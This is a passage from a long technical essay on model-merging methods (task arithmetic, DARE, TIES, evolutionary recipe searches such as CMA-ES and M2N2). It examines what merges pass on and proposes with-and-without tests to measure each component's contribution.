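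The comparison holds for whole adapters, each with a skill the others lacked. But the scores are averages over all three families, which puts a specialist in one family at a disadvantage. The merges won largely because they were the only models competent in all three. With the 1.7-billion-parameter base, for example, the merged model scored 0.32 on its worst family, while the best specialist scored 0.13 on its worst. The evidence for plain averaging is also weaker than it looks from the headline scores. At 0.5 billion parameters, averaging beat the best specialist overall in four of five runs, which was not statistically significant, whereas a TIES merge had a clear advantage. None of these experiments tested whether merging can keep a useful part of an adapter and drop a harmful part.

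### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic adds the task vectors and multiplies the sum by one number:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ Σ τᵢ

Setting λ to 1/N gives averaging. A larger λ counteracts dilution, but it also enlarges the updates that the parents share. With three parents and λ = 1, an update found in only one parent keeps its full size, but an update found in all three is tripled, so no single λ is right for both.

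λ multiplies a whole task vector, so it scales everything in the vector together. In the worked example, adding the carrier's task vector at strength λ changes the score by λ × (4 − 6), or −2λ. The best strength from 0 to 1 is therefore 0, which loses *a*. Giving each parent its own λ and tuning the values with a search over recipes doesn't help, because *a* and *x* come from the same parent and so share a λ.

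Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned CLIP models, which match images to text, on eight image tasks, from satellite pictures to traffic signs. Adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best model made from all eight kept 91.2%. The vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, which may be why they interfered so little. The largest exceptions were among related tasks, such as recognising digits. Weight disentanglement, the related idea that each vector acts only on its own task's inputs, matters for measuring contributions.

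Task vectors can also be subtracted. For the largest CLIP model tested, subtraction lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size had the same effect on ImageNet but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9.

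These results showed that a whole task vector can have a fairly predictable effect in a new combination, but they provide little evidence about what its individual parts do. For example, subtracting the task vector for toxic comments reverses everything that fine-tuning on those comments changed, including anything harmless or useful.

Task arithmetic can separate parts of an update only when another task vector contains the unwanted part. If a second training run had produced *x* without *a*, subtracting its vector from the carrier's would leave *a*. Ilharco and colleagues used this kind of subtraction in what they call task analogies, to build a model that recognises positive and negative Yelp reviews using labelled reviews only from Amazon. They took the task vector for judging Amazon reviews, subtracted one for the general language of Amazon reviews and added one for the language of Yelp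 reviews. For a mid-sized T5 language model, accuracy on Yelp rose from 92.3% to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. The gain was small, and a developer must know what to subtract and have a model that isolates it.

### DARE

DARE drops each entry of a task vector with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p:

τ̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ τ / (1 − p), where each entry of m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

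The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With p = 0.9, one change in ten is kept and multiplied by ten. Every change has the same chance of being kept, whatever it contributes.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses rescaling to explain why models can keep their abilities after losing most of their fine-tuning changes. Each unit in a network adds up many inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If a fraction 1 − p of the changes to the weights is kept, and each remaining change is multiplied by 1/(1 − p), the expected sum stays the same. Without rescaling, dropping just 30% or 40% of the changes noticeably hurt performance.

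DARE keeps the expected value of a unit's sum correct, but a single draw can be far from it. Suppose 10,000 changes contribute equally to the sum. With a drop probability of p = 0.9, the typical error is about 3% of their total effect, and with p = 0.99 it is about 10%. If one change produces the whole effect, DARE at p = 0.9 removes it nine times out of ten and otherwise makes it ten times too large. DARE therefore preserves a component that is spread over many weights, but can delete or greatly amplify one that is concentrated in a few.

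*DARE the Extreme* (2024) confirms that performance declines at high drop rates, and attributes this to the rescaling factor and to the mean and variance of the changes' effects. Yu and colleagues found that DARE also stops working when weights move by about 0.03, as they can in continued pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moves them by less than 0.002.

In the worked example, DARE would not separate *a* from *x* if both are spread over many weights. Each random draw keeps about a tenth of the changes behind each component and enlarges them tenfold, so both components survive. DARE helps merging by making the parents' changes collide less often. With two parents and p = 0.9, both parents' changes survive at only one position in a hundred. But if the developer then uses task arithmetic, the expected merged weights are the same as without DARE.

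*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that dropping changes at random is sufficient for preserving performance but not necessary. On this account, the editing only needs to be random with respect to the product of each change and the loss gradient, which is a first-order estimate of how much the change affects the loss. So DARE preserves what a model can do because whether a change survives is unrelated to how much it contributes. A rule that favoured helpful changes would alter the model's performance, as selection is supposed to do.

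### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a rule for two problems with averaging. Small, unimportant changes in some parents dilute an important change in another, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. TIES has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.
2. Elect a sign. At each weight, add up the trimmed changes from all parents. The sign of the total becomes the elected sign.
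3. Merge. At each weight, take the mean of the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros and changes with the opposite sign.

The developer then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base. The standard recipe keeps 20% of the entries and sets λ to 1.

The third step removes the dilution that Jenkin's objection describes. If only one parent's change survives at a weight, the mean has only one member, and the change isn't divided by N. The table shows what three rules do at a single weight, given changes that have already survived trimming:

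| Changes in three parents | Averaging | Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | TIES, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6, 0, 0 | +0.20 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | +0.30 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
| +0.4, −0.3, −0.2 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| +0.4, −0.3, 0 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.40 |

TIES comes closer than averaging to passing on each change whole or not at all. But whether it passes on a change depends on the other changes in the same host and in the other parents.

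Trimming makes a component's survival depend on the other changes in its host. Suppose a task vector has four entries, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05), and TIES keeps the largest half, including the second entry. If training had instead changed the third weight by 0.6, TIES would keep 0.6 and 0.5 and set the 0.4 to zero, even though the second weight and its usefulness are the same in both cases. Because TIES keeps a fixed number of entries from each host, a neighbour's success can harm a component, whereas in hitchhiking a component benefits from a successful neighbour.

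Because of the sign election in TIES, whether one parent's change reaches the child depends on the other parents' changes. In the third row of the table, one parent changes a weight by +0.4 and the others change it by −0.3 and −0.2. The negative changes total −0.5, which outweighs +0.4, so TIES discards the +0.4, the largest of the three changes, and changes the child's weight by the average of the other two, −0.25.

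Trimming can also change the result of the election. If the parent with the −0.2 had had larger changes elsewhere, trimming would have removed the −0.2 before the election. The total would then have been positive, and the child would have received the full +0.4, as in the last row. A change to an unrelated weight in one parent can therefore determine whether another parent's change reaches the child.

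Yadav and colleagues found that TIES usually beat the alternatives. Merging eight fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model gave an average accuracy of 65.8% with averaging, 70.1% with task arithmetic and 73.6% with TIES, though the separate fine-tuned models averaged 90.5%. They also tested TIES with one step removed at a time. With small adapters, the score fell from 70.7 to 67.5 when they included zeros in the mean, but only to 70.6 when they skipped trimming. With a fully fine-tuned T5 model, it fell from 74.5 to 72.6 with zeros included and to 73.0 without trimming. Preventing dilution therefore seems to account for more of the benefit than removing small changes, at least for adapters.

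The sign election is a weaker part of TIES. Yadav and colleagues trained one model jointly on all eleven tasks in their adapter test and used the signs of its parameter changes instead of the elected signs. The merged model's score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. A vote weighted by the size of the changes therefore often produces a worse sign than joint training does, and these wrong signs lower the score by several points.

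Trimming every task vector to the same share also affects parents unequally. If a developer merged the three agents that Yuan and colleagues studied and kept 20% of each task vector, the coding agent would lose nothing, since training changed only 3.2% of its weights. The long-text agent would lose nearly two thirds of its changes. A change of the same size and usefulness could therefore survive in one agent and not in the other, depending only on how widely training had spread each agent's changes.

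### How one part of an update affects another

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Yet Coupled*, measured how strongly TIES's treatment of one part of an update depends on the rest. They split the update to each weight matrix into two parts:

Δᵢ = Tᵢ + Rᵢ

The orientation part, T, rotates directions that already exist in the base matrix. The structural part, R, alters how those directions relate to each other or adds new ones. To compute T, they express the update in a set of perpendicular directions Q taken from the base matrix, as G = QᵀΔ, and keep the half of G that changes sign when rows and columns swap places:

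T = Q (G − Gᵀ)/2

Everything else is R. The two parts are at right angles, so one might expect a merge to treat them independently.

Averaging and task arithmetic with a fixed λ do so in one sense. Both rules are linear, which means that merging the complete updates gives the same result as merging the T parts and the R parts separately and adding the results:

λ Σ (Tᵢ + Rᵢ) = λ Σ Tᵢ + λ Σ Rᵢ

Therefore, neither R nor T can affect how the rule treats the other, but the two are still linked because the same λ multiplies both.

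With TIES, one part of a change can affect how the other is merged. Suppose two parents have T parts of +0.3 and −0.2 at one weight. If there are no other changes at that weight, TIES elects the positive sign and the child gets +0.3. Now suppose the second parent also has an R part of −0.2 there. The complete changes are then +0.3 and −0.4, so TIES elects the negative sign and discards the first parent's change. The child's T part is now −0.2, although neither parent's T part has changed.

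To measure this effect in real models, Wang and colleagues took five specialists that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B for coding, mathematics, science, common sense and social reasoning. They held each T fixed and multiplied each R by a strength that they raised step by step. At every strength they merged the T parts twice, once with the signs and parents that TIES chose from the complete updates and once with those it chose from the T parts alone. Both merges used the same trimming, so any difference between them had to come from the sign election and the choice of parents that follows from it.

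The difference grew as R became stronger, so how the merge treated a fixed part of the update depended on what else its host had learned. The full dependence under TIES may be larger, because the shared trimming excludes competition for places among the values that are kept. Handling the parts separately also gave a better average score on a coding test and a mathematics test at every strength of R above zero.

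The practical effect was small, however. Applying TIES to the two parts separately raised its average over five tasks by 0.26 points, from 55.82 to 56.08, and the same change raised DARE's average by 0.56. Wang and colleagues also built a complete merge rule, DiGA, which separates the parts, removes overlap between the parents' directions and adjusts the strength of the result. It scored 59.18 on specialists trained with LoRA, 0.48 points above the best competing rule, and 58.60 on specialists trained with another adapter method, 1.28 points above the best competing rule.

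The separation accounts for less than half of DiGA's advantage on the second set. Removing the separation lowered the score by only 0.36 points, to 58.24. DiGA also processes the parents one after another, and its score ranged from 57.04 to 58.67 across all 120 possible orders. The main result used one of the better orders.

The two parts are geometric pieces of an update rather than skills, and each contains something useful for all five tasks. The base model scored 46.19, and DiGA scored 51.90 with only the T parts and 55.56 with only the R parts. With both, it scored 58.60, below the 61.27 it would have reached if the gains added up. Each part's contribution therefore depends partly on whether the other is present, which is epistasis. So even a rule that treats the parts separately would be handling components whose effects are not fixed.

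What the child inherits can also change a lot while its score barely changes. When Wang and colleagues applied TIES separately to the two parts, the merged update differed from the ordinary TIES update by 59% of that update's length, while the score changed by a quarter of a point. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight specialists and found that averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES performed almost alike for instruction-tuned models with 64 billion parameters. The simplest rule may then be enough for somebody who only wants a good merged model, but similar scores don't show that the rules passed on the same components. Large models may have enough redundancy for different selections of changes to work equally well.

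### Size as a stand-in for usefulness

TIES keeps large changes and gives them more weight in the election, so its value as a form of selection depends on whether large changes are more useful. There is good evidence that they matter more on average. Yadav and colleagues found that eleven specialists performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their changes as with all of them. Reversing the signs of more and more of the largest 20% or 30% steadily destroyed performance, while reversing the rest had little effect.

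Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace*, found the same for whole layers. They added a fine-tuned model's changes to the base model one layer at a time, and got the best results when they started with the layers that had changed most. This order remained the best after they rescaled every layer's change to the same size, so those layers helped because of the direction of their changes as well as the size.

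They also used size to set the strength of each part of a merge. With eight tasks and a small CLIP model, accuracy was 86.7% without this scaling, 88.4% when they strengthened the larger parts and weakened the smaller ones, and 82.9% when they did the opposite. With 20 tasks, the figures in the same order were 78.1%, 81.3% and 72.6%. Reversing the scaling should not have made so much difference if size had nothing to do with usefulness.

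But the same work also shows where size misleads. Dropping some of an update's singular directions changes the layer's output by an expected squared error of

Σ σᵢ² E[(vᵢᵀx)²]

where the sum runs over the dropped directions, x is the input, and σ and v are again a direction's strength and input pattern. A direction's effect depends on its strength and on how often inputs contain its pattern. Suppose one direction has a strength of 1 but the average squared match with the inputs is only 0.01, while another has a strength of 0.2 and an average squared match of 1. Dropping the stronger direction causes an error of 0.01, and dropping the weaker one causes an error of 0.04. A rule that looks only at the weights would keep the wrong one.

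Li and colleagues therefore ran 32 unlabelled examples through each specialist and chose directions by how much they changed the layer's output. With eight tasks, this gave 88.4% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for choosing directions by their strength in the weights. Even examples from an unrelated image collection gave 88.3%. Strength in the weights is therefore a reasonable way to choose directions, but a small amount of data can improve the choice.

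This better measure still captures influence, and a change that greatly alters a layer's output may help the model or harm it. Fine-tuning on a task mostly produces changes that help with that task, so within one specialist and one test, the more influential changes tend to be more useful. This can fail when the fine-tuning also damages something that its own data never exercise. In the worked example, *x* moves the score by 6 points and *a* by only 4. If their sizes reflect their influence, a rule that can keep only one of them will keep *x*. To choose *a*, somebody has to score the merged models.

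## Searching over merge recipes by measured performance

A developer can search over merge recipes by building models from several of them, testing the models on the same questions, and using the scores to decide which recipes to keep and which to try next. This adds the selection that averaging, task arithmetic and TIES lack. But the developer can use the scores to separate two components' contributions only if the recipes vary those components separately. In the worked example, a search that can switch *a* and *x* on and off separately finds the 54-point model within four tests, while a search over the strength of the carrier's whole task vector never finds it.

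Most merge recipes have continuous settings, such as mixing weights, so developers can't test every combination. Gradient descent is hard to use because a benchmark score is a count of right answers, which changes in jumps. Developers mostly use evolutionary algorithms, which need only the scores.

### How CMA-ES works

The standard choice is CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, derives it step by step. A recipe with n settings is a point x with n coordinates, and the algorithm keeps a cloud of promising recipes around a centre m. The cloud is a normal distribution with an overall width σ and a covariance matrix C, which describes how much each setting varies and which settings vary together. Each generation goes as follows:

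1. Sample. Draw a population of recipes, x = m + σy, where each step y comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C.
2. Score. Build and test a merged model for each recipe, then rank the recipes.
3. Move the centre. Set m to a weighted average of roughly the better half of the recipes, with the largest weights for the best.
4. Adapt the covariance. Make the kinds of steps that led to good recipes more likely next time.
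5. Adapt the width. Enlarge σ if the centre keeps moving in one direction, and reduce it if successive moves cancel out.

Step 4 uses the formula

C_new = (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c₁ ppᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the selected steps, with the same weights w as in step 3. The vector p is a running total of the centre's recent moves, and c₁ and c_μ are learning rates. Suppose a recipe has two settings that start out uncorrelated, c_μ is 0.2, and we ignore the running total. If each selected step either raises both settings by one unit or lowers both by one unit, every yyᵀ is a matrix of ones. C then has 1 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, so the next recipes will tend to raise or lower the two settings together.

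For step 5, de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2026), in *The Modular CMA-ES*, give the usual rule as

σ_new = σ × exp[ (c_σ/d_σ) (‖p_σ‖ / E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1) ]

where p_σ is another running total of moves, rescaled to remove the effect of C, and c_σ and d_σ control the speed of the change. The fraction compares the length of this total with its expected length if selection were random.

A correlation in C shows which joint changes have worked. It does not establish epistasis, where one setting's effect depends on the value of the other. Hansen illustrates step 4 with a score that depends only on the sum of two settings, so each has the same effect whatever the other's value. The cloud still stretches along the diagonal, because that is the direction of improvement.

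Hansen also estimates that learning C takes roughly n²/μ_eff generations, where μ_eff is the effective number of selected recipes, usually about a quarter of the population. This is about 16 generations with 6 settings and a population of 9, and about 160 with 32 settings and a population of 25. The algorithm can still move the centre before then, but it has little information about which settings to change together.

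### Japanese maths models

Akiba, Shing and colleagues used CMA-ES to build a language model that solves maths problems in Japanese (*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They started from three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B: Shisa Gamma, which is good at Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel, which are good at maths in English. An answer counted as correct only if its final number was right and its reasoning was in Japanese.

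Their first search combined the weights with DARE and TIES. The method allows separate settings for every layer, but the 7-billion-parameter model they reported uses only two settings for each parent, six in total. These are a mixing weight and a density, which is the share of the parent's changes that DARE keeps. They also tried giving groups of layers their own settings but saw no notable improvement, which they attribute to limited data. Each of the search's 1,000 trials scored a merged model on 1,069 translated problems, and they kept the highest-scoring recipe.

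The second search left all weights unchanged and looked for a new sequence of layers. Akiba and colleagues lined up three copies of the two models' 64 layers, which gave 192 slots. The recipe specified whether to use or skip the layer in each slot. It also contained scaling factors for jumps between layers, since a layer may receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. There are about 6 × 10^57 ways to use or skip the layers, of which CMA-ES tried 12,800, in 100 generations of 128 candidates. Akiba and colleagues then combined the two methods by using the merged model from the first search as a parent in the second.

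| Model | Japanese maths (%) | General Japanese (average of nine tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, no search | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE with TIES, no search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| DARE with TIES, searched | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Layer sequence, searched | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The maths scores come from 250 problems that were not used in the search. With the same parents and merge rule, searching for the settings raised the score from 35.2 to 52.0. The 35.2 baseline used one set of values from a popular guide to merging, so adjusting the values by hand might have closed some of the gap. Fine-tuning a parent on the 1,069 problems reached at most 43.2. The difference between 52.0 and 55.2 is only eight problems, and the model that scored 55.2 is worse at general Japanese.

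WizardMath gets 83.2% on the English version of the test, so its low score on the Japanese version mostly reflects weak Japanese. When Akiba and colleagues examined a larger merged model, they found problems that its maths parent had reasoned through correctly but answered in English. The score therefore resembles the circuit that was split between two layers, where the effect was u × v. Mathematical skill and Japanese each add little to the score without the other. A merge can gain a lot by combining them, but there is no single figure for what either contributes.

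### Competition between models for examples

CMA-ES searches over settings for parts whose boundaries the developer has already set. Abrantes and colleagues' algorithm, M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), also searches over the boundaries. It keeps an archive of models, picks two, and merges them with the randomly placed cut described earlier. It blends the weights by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The merged model, or child, enters the archive if it beats the worst model there. A child keeps its parents' boundaries and can add another, so the number of separately mixed blocks can grow over the generations.

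M2N2 also changes what counts as a good model. Its fitness for model i is

f(θᵢ) = Σⱼ cⱼ s(xⱼ|θᵢ) / (zⱼ + ε)

where s is the model's score on example xⱼ, zⱼ is the total score of all models in the archive on that example, cⱼ is the amount of credit available, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If answers are simply right or wrong, cⱼ is 1 and the models that solve an example share one point. In an archive of 20, a model that solves 50 examples that every other model also solves gets 2.5 points. One that solves only three examples, but is alone in solving them, gets 3.

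Sharing the credit may help with the problem of the poor host. The carrier of *a* has a lower total score than the base, 48 to 50. But if *a* lets the carrier solve questions that no other model can, sharing the credit may keep the carrier in the archive long enough for a merge to separate *a* from *x*. It also protects *x* until then, so a merge with a suitable cut is still needed.

The choice of parents follows the same idea. The algorithm draws the first parent, A, according to fitness and the second, B, according to an attraction score:

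g(A, B) = Σⱼ cⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) × max( s(xⱼ|B) − s(xⱼ|A), 0 )

B is an attractive merge partner for A if it succeeds where A fails, especially on examples that few models solve. This criterion ignores B's failures, which is risky unless the merge can exclude them.

Abrantes and colleagues first tried M2N2 on MNIST, images of handwritten digits, with networks of 19,210 weights. M2N2 started from random weights and used random mutations as well as merges. It clearly beat the other merging methods over ten runs. It was about as accurate as CMA-ES optimizing the weights directly, and took about 1 hour instead of 15. An ordinary genetic algorithm did better with merging than without it for the first 12,000 steps, but then settled on a worse solution because its models had become too similar. Split points and attraction made little difference in this experiment.

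Split points mattered much more when the search began with two trained specialists, one for the digits 0 to 4 and the other for 5 to 9, and used no mutation. This is consistent with split points being useful mainly when the networks have trained structure to exchange. Networks with different random weights have no matching positions, so an early merge between them is closer to a random jump.

### Maths and web shopping

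The more demanding test merged WizardMath-7B with AgentEvol-7B, a model trained to act in simulated environments, including an online shop. Both use the Llama 2 architecture. Each method could test 1,000 merged models, and the figures below are averages over three runs.

| Model or method | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| Agent specialist | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
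| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.34 | 85.75 | 63.04 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.34 | 87.95 | 61.15 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.20 | 87.91 | 60.05 |
| CMA-ES, one ratio per layer | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |

M2N2 had the best average, but its maths score was 34 points below the maths specialist's, a drop of nearly half. Sending each question to the right specialist would give an average of 81.55. If a few cuts could separate the blocks containing the two skills, and neither skill depended on the rest of its original model, a good search should have come closer to that average. We can't tell from the scores whether the cuts split the maths components, the components worked badly in the merged model, or the search was too short.

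Abrantes and colleagues ran ablations, removing one feature at a time, and the results give modest support to split points. Removing split points lowered the score by 2.34 points, and the runs without them had a standard deviation of 1.34. Removing attraction lowered the score by 0.45, too little to distinguish from chance. Competition for examples may matter most, since the ordinary genetic algorithm lacks it and scored 3 points below the version of M2N2 without attraction.

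CMA-ES did much worse. Abrantes and colleagues suggest that this was because of fixed layer boundaries, but I doubt that is the main reason.

Without split points, M2N2 mixes whole models, and since every model in the archive descends from the same two specialists, it is in effect searching over a single ratio. CMA-ES could have used the same recipe, apart from any weights outside the 32 layers, by setting its 32 ratios to the same value. So a recipe scoring about 61 points was available within the fixed boundaries, but CMA-ES did not find it. With a population of 25, 1,000 tests allow only 40 generations, while learning C would take about 160.

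### What the newer searches keep linked

Several methods from 2026 also select merges by score, but they differ in how finely they divide the parents. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes the coarsest method. Its crossover takes a weighted average of two parents' whole task vectors, so everything a parent learned stays linked. A mutation step then randomly changes the strengths of some singular directions in each weight matrix. This can weaken one direction relative to another, but no direction moves from one parent to the other on its own.

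The scoring is new. A large language model keeps writing tasks, making them harder or easier depending on how many of the current models solve them. The algorithm favours models whose successes differ from those of better models. At the end it selects a group of models and counts a question as covered if any member answers it correctly. Across four model families, groups of eight covered about 2% more than eight attempts by an ordinary instruction-tuned model. This kind of selection can preserve a rare skill, but the skill may stay in its original model because the group gets credit for it anyway.

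Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, go down to the tensor, which is a single array of weights such as one matrix in one layer. Each tensor T gets its own mixing ratio:

θ_child(T) = θ_base(T) + (1 − r_T) Δ_A(T) + r_T Δ_B(T)

where Δ_A and Δ_B are the parents' changes to the base. The search doesn't set these ratios one by one. It evolves 14 numbers, including one for all attention tensors, one for all feed-forward tensors (the other main part of a transformer layer) and one for each of six blocks of layers. It then blends the resulting ratios with a diagnostic estimate of each tensor's importance. Two tensors of the same kind in the same block can differ only through the diagnostic.

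Most of the selection in Darwin Family also happens before anyone builds a model. Candidate recipes are screened with a proxy score that takes little compute, and only the few that pass are merged and benchmarked. The main result is a 27-billion-parameter model that scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, against 85.5% and 86.2% for its parents. The gain over the better parent is between one and two questions, although Kim and colleagues averaged over repeated runs.

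The method with the finest divisions is in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging*. It alternates merging with pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, and the other parent's weights can then fill the empty positions. This separates weights within a layer, but by size, as trimming does in TIES. The remaining weights of a layer share a mixing ratio:

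λ_A = (s_A + ω_A) / (s_A + ω_A + s_B + ω_B)

Here s is a parent's score as a whole model, and ω depends on how sparse the parent is in that layer. A higher-scoring parent therefore gets a larger share of every layer, including the layers where its version is worse, which is a clear case of linkage. The formula also dilutes the weights it passes on. If A has a zero at some position and the two parents have equal shares, the child gets half of B's weight there.

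Zhang and colleagues merged a maths model and a multilingual model, each with 3 billion parameters. Their best version averaged 0.484 on two tests, compared with 0.472 for particle swarm optimisation (another evolutionary search) and 0.464 for task arithmetic. The improvement over task arithmetic was all in maths. On the multilingual test, their model scored 0.170, below task arithmetic (0.187) and slightly above particle swarm optimisation (0.164).

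### From a good recipe to good components

A successful search shows that a recipe works, but there are several reasons to hesitate before concluding that the components with high settings are good and the ones left out are bad.

Selection acts on the recipe as a whole. When CMA-ES moves its centre towards the best recipes, it takes all their settings, including any that had no effect. A setting with no effect therefore moves at random, typically by σ/√μ_eff per generation. In the search by Akiba and colleagues, σ began at one sixth and the population was 9, so such a setting would move by about 0.1 in the first generation, on a scale where all settings started at 0.5. Its final value could look selected even though it was reached by chance.

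A setting can also be high for reasons unrelated to usefulness. The best recipe that Akiba and colleagues found gave the three parents similar mixing weights but kept a much larger share of Shisa Gamma's changes. They take this higher density as a sign that the Japanese model was critical. They also offer a second explanation, which seems at least as good. Shisa Gamma's makers had trained its Japanese predecessor on 100 billion words and word pieces, and DARE tends to damage models that have moved that far from their base. The high density may therefore reflect Shisa Gamma's sensitivity to DARE as well as its contribution.

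They did once test a component that a search had rejected. In an experiment with 13-billion-parameter models, the best layer sequence skipped layer 30 of the maths parent, MetaMath. Removing only that layer from MetaMath raised its score from 8% to 10%. This is the right kind of check, and the result is consistent with skipping the layer. But the improvement was only five problems out of 250, and the full recipe scored 23.2%, so most of the recipe's gain must have come from other changes or from how the changes worked together.

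A pattern that recurs across searches is better evidence than a single recipe. Kim and colleagues found that evolved recipes for models of three sizes all took attention mainly from one parent, with ratios of 0.15 to 0.32, and feed-forward layers mainly from the other, with ratios of 0.84 to 0.92. They see this as a regularity of the architecture. But they used the same diagnostic to set the starting point of each search, and the attention always came from the more general parent and the feed-forward layers from the more specialised one. The pattern could therefore reflect the starting points or the parents' roles instead. Swapping the parents' roles, or starting some searches at random, would help to distinguish these explanations.

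Kim and colleagues' ablation has a similar weakness. Without the diagnostic, the score fell from 86.9% to 84.4%, below both parents, but they kept all the other settings at the values that had evolved alongside the diagnostic. A new search without it might have found different values and done better. Settings in a recipe can depend on one another, just as components do, so removing one from a finished recipe measures its effect only in that recipe.

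### Few tests and a fixed pool of parents

The number of tests limits what a search can find. Akiba and colleagues added models unrelated to Japanese or maths, such as German and biomedical models, to their three useful parents. With no extra models, a slightly modified version of their search scored 50.0. With one, two, four and eight extra models, it scored 46.8, 46.8, 48.4 and 40.8. They reasonably describe this as robust, since performance never collapsed. But the search could always have given the extra models no weight, so an ideal search would have stayed near 50. Evidently, the search needs enough tests to detect that a parent is useless before it can exclude it, and every added parent brings two more settings.

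CMA-ES is a sensible way to find a good recipe, but it makes a component's average effect harder to estimate from the search record. It uses only the ranking of recipes, so one that wins by 20 points has the same influence on the search as one that wins by 0.1. The recipes also become more alike as the search narrows, so later tests provide less information about how a component would perform in other combinations.

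The pool of parents sets another limit. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, point out that a merge with non-negative weights that add up to 1,

θ_merged = Σ wᵢθᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1,

always lies in the region between its parents. For three parents, this is a flat triangle in a space with billions of dimensions. Larger weights can take the merge outside the triangle, and separate settings for each layer add more possibilities, but all the ingredients still come from the parents. Wang and colleagues apply the same argument to TIES, which isn't quite right, because TIES decides weight by weight and can leave the triangle.

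Merging is still like recombination, which doesn't create new alleles either. In biology, mutation does that, and Wang and colleagues add an equivalent in their method, MERGEvolve. It starts from a merged model, then repeatedly adds random noise to all the weights and moves towards the variants that score best. They report that the resulting model solved 13.95% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, a science test, that all the original experts had got wrong. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing could do as well. They also report 2.26% on MATH, which is harder to explain by luck because a model has to produce the answer itself.

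### Replacing a parent with a random one

Even when a search that includes merging beats one that doesn't, the exchange of components may not be the reason. A merge is also a large change to a model, and large changes can help a search that is stuck. *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search* (Jones, 1995) proposed a simple test to separate these explanations in genetic algorithms. The researcher runs the algorithm as usual, then runs it again with one parent in every crossover replaced by a randomly generated individual. The second version makes similar jumps, but the random parent has nothing useful to pass on. If it does equally well, exchanging information within the population isn't helping, and large random mutations would be enough.

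Jones called the second version headless chicken crossover, and it matched or beat ordinary crossover on some problems. *Subtree Crossover* (1997) reports that both random versions also matched or beat ordinary crossover for programs represented as trees, where ordinary crossover swaps branches between two programs. Crossover can therefore appear to help on problems where recombination contributes nothing.

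In model merging, a random partner whose weights are all random would ruin almost any merge, so real parents would beat it too easily. A fairer partner would be the shared base plus a random update that matches the size of the real parent's update in each layer. The search should get the same number of tests with either partner. Another search could also vary only the strength of the first parent's update, because mixing with a useless partner can shrink that update, and shrinking alone sometimes helps.

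The nearest existing comparison is an ablation by Wang and colleagues, who started MERGEvolve's random search from the best single expert instead of a merge of ten. The score fell from 37.00 to 29.80 on DROP, a test of reading and reasoning, and from 15.45 to 12.90 on MATH. This suggests that the other experts supplied something that noise did not. But the random search was a weak alternative, since it left the expert slightly worse on both tests. It is also unclear how much the experts contributed to the merge, because its formula multiplies their updates by a factor that Wang and colleagues list as 0.00001. If they used that value when merging, the merged starting point was practically the base model.

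The control matters more for some results than for others. A random update is very unlikely to supply the Japanese ability that raised Akiba and colleagues' score from 30.0 to 52.0, so recombination of whole parents is the natural explanation. But a search that tries many small changes to a strong model and keeps the best might achieve the 0.7-point gain in *Darwin Family* without a second parent.

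## Measuring a component's contribution apart from its host

A search over merge recipes can produce a good model, but the search record doesn't reliably show what each component contributed. To measure that, a developer has to compare the model with and without the component while keeping the rest fixed. The four-way table in the worked example shows this comparison for *a* and *x*. With many components, there are too many combinations to build, so the developer has to test a sample.

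### With and without, on several backgrounds

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the component and the version to compare it with, usually the base model's.
2. Draw several backgrounds at random. A background is a merge of other components from the pool in which people might use this one.
3. For each background, build two models that differ only in the component.
4. Score both models on the same questions, including some that have nothing to do with the component's own task.
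5. Average the differences, and report how widely they vary as well as their mean.

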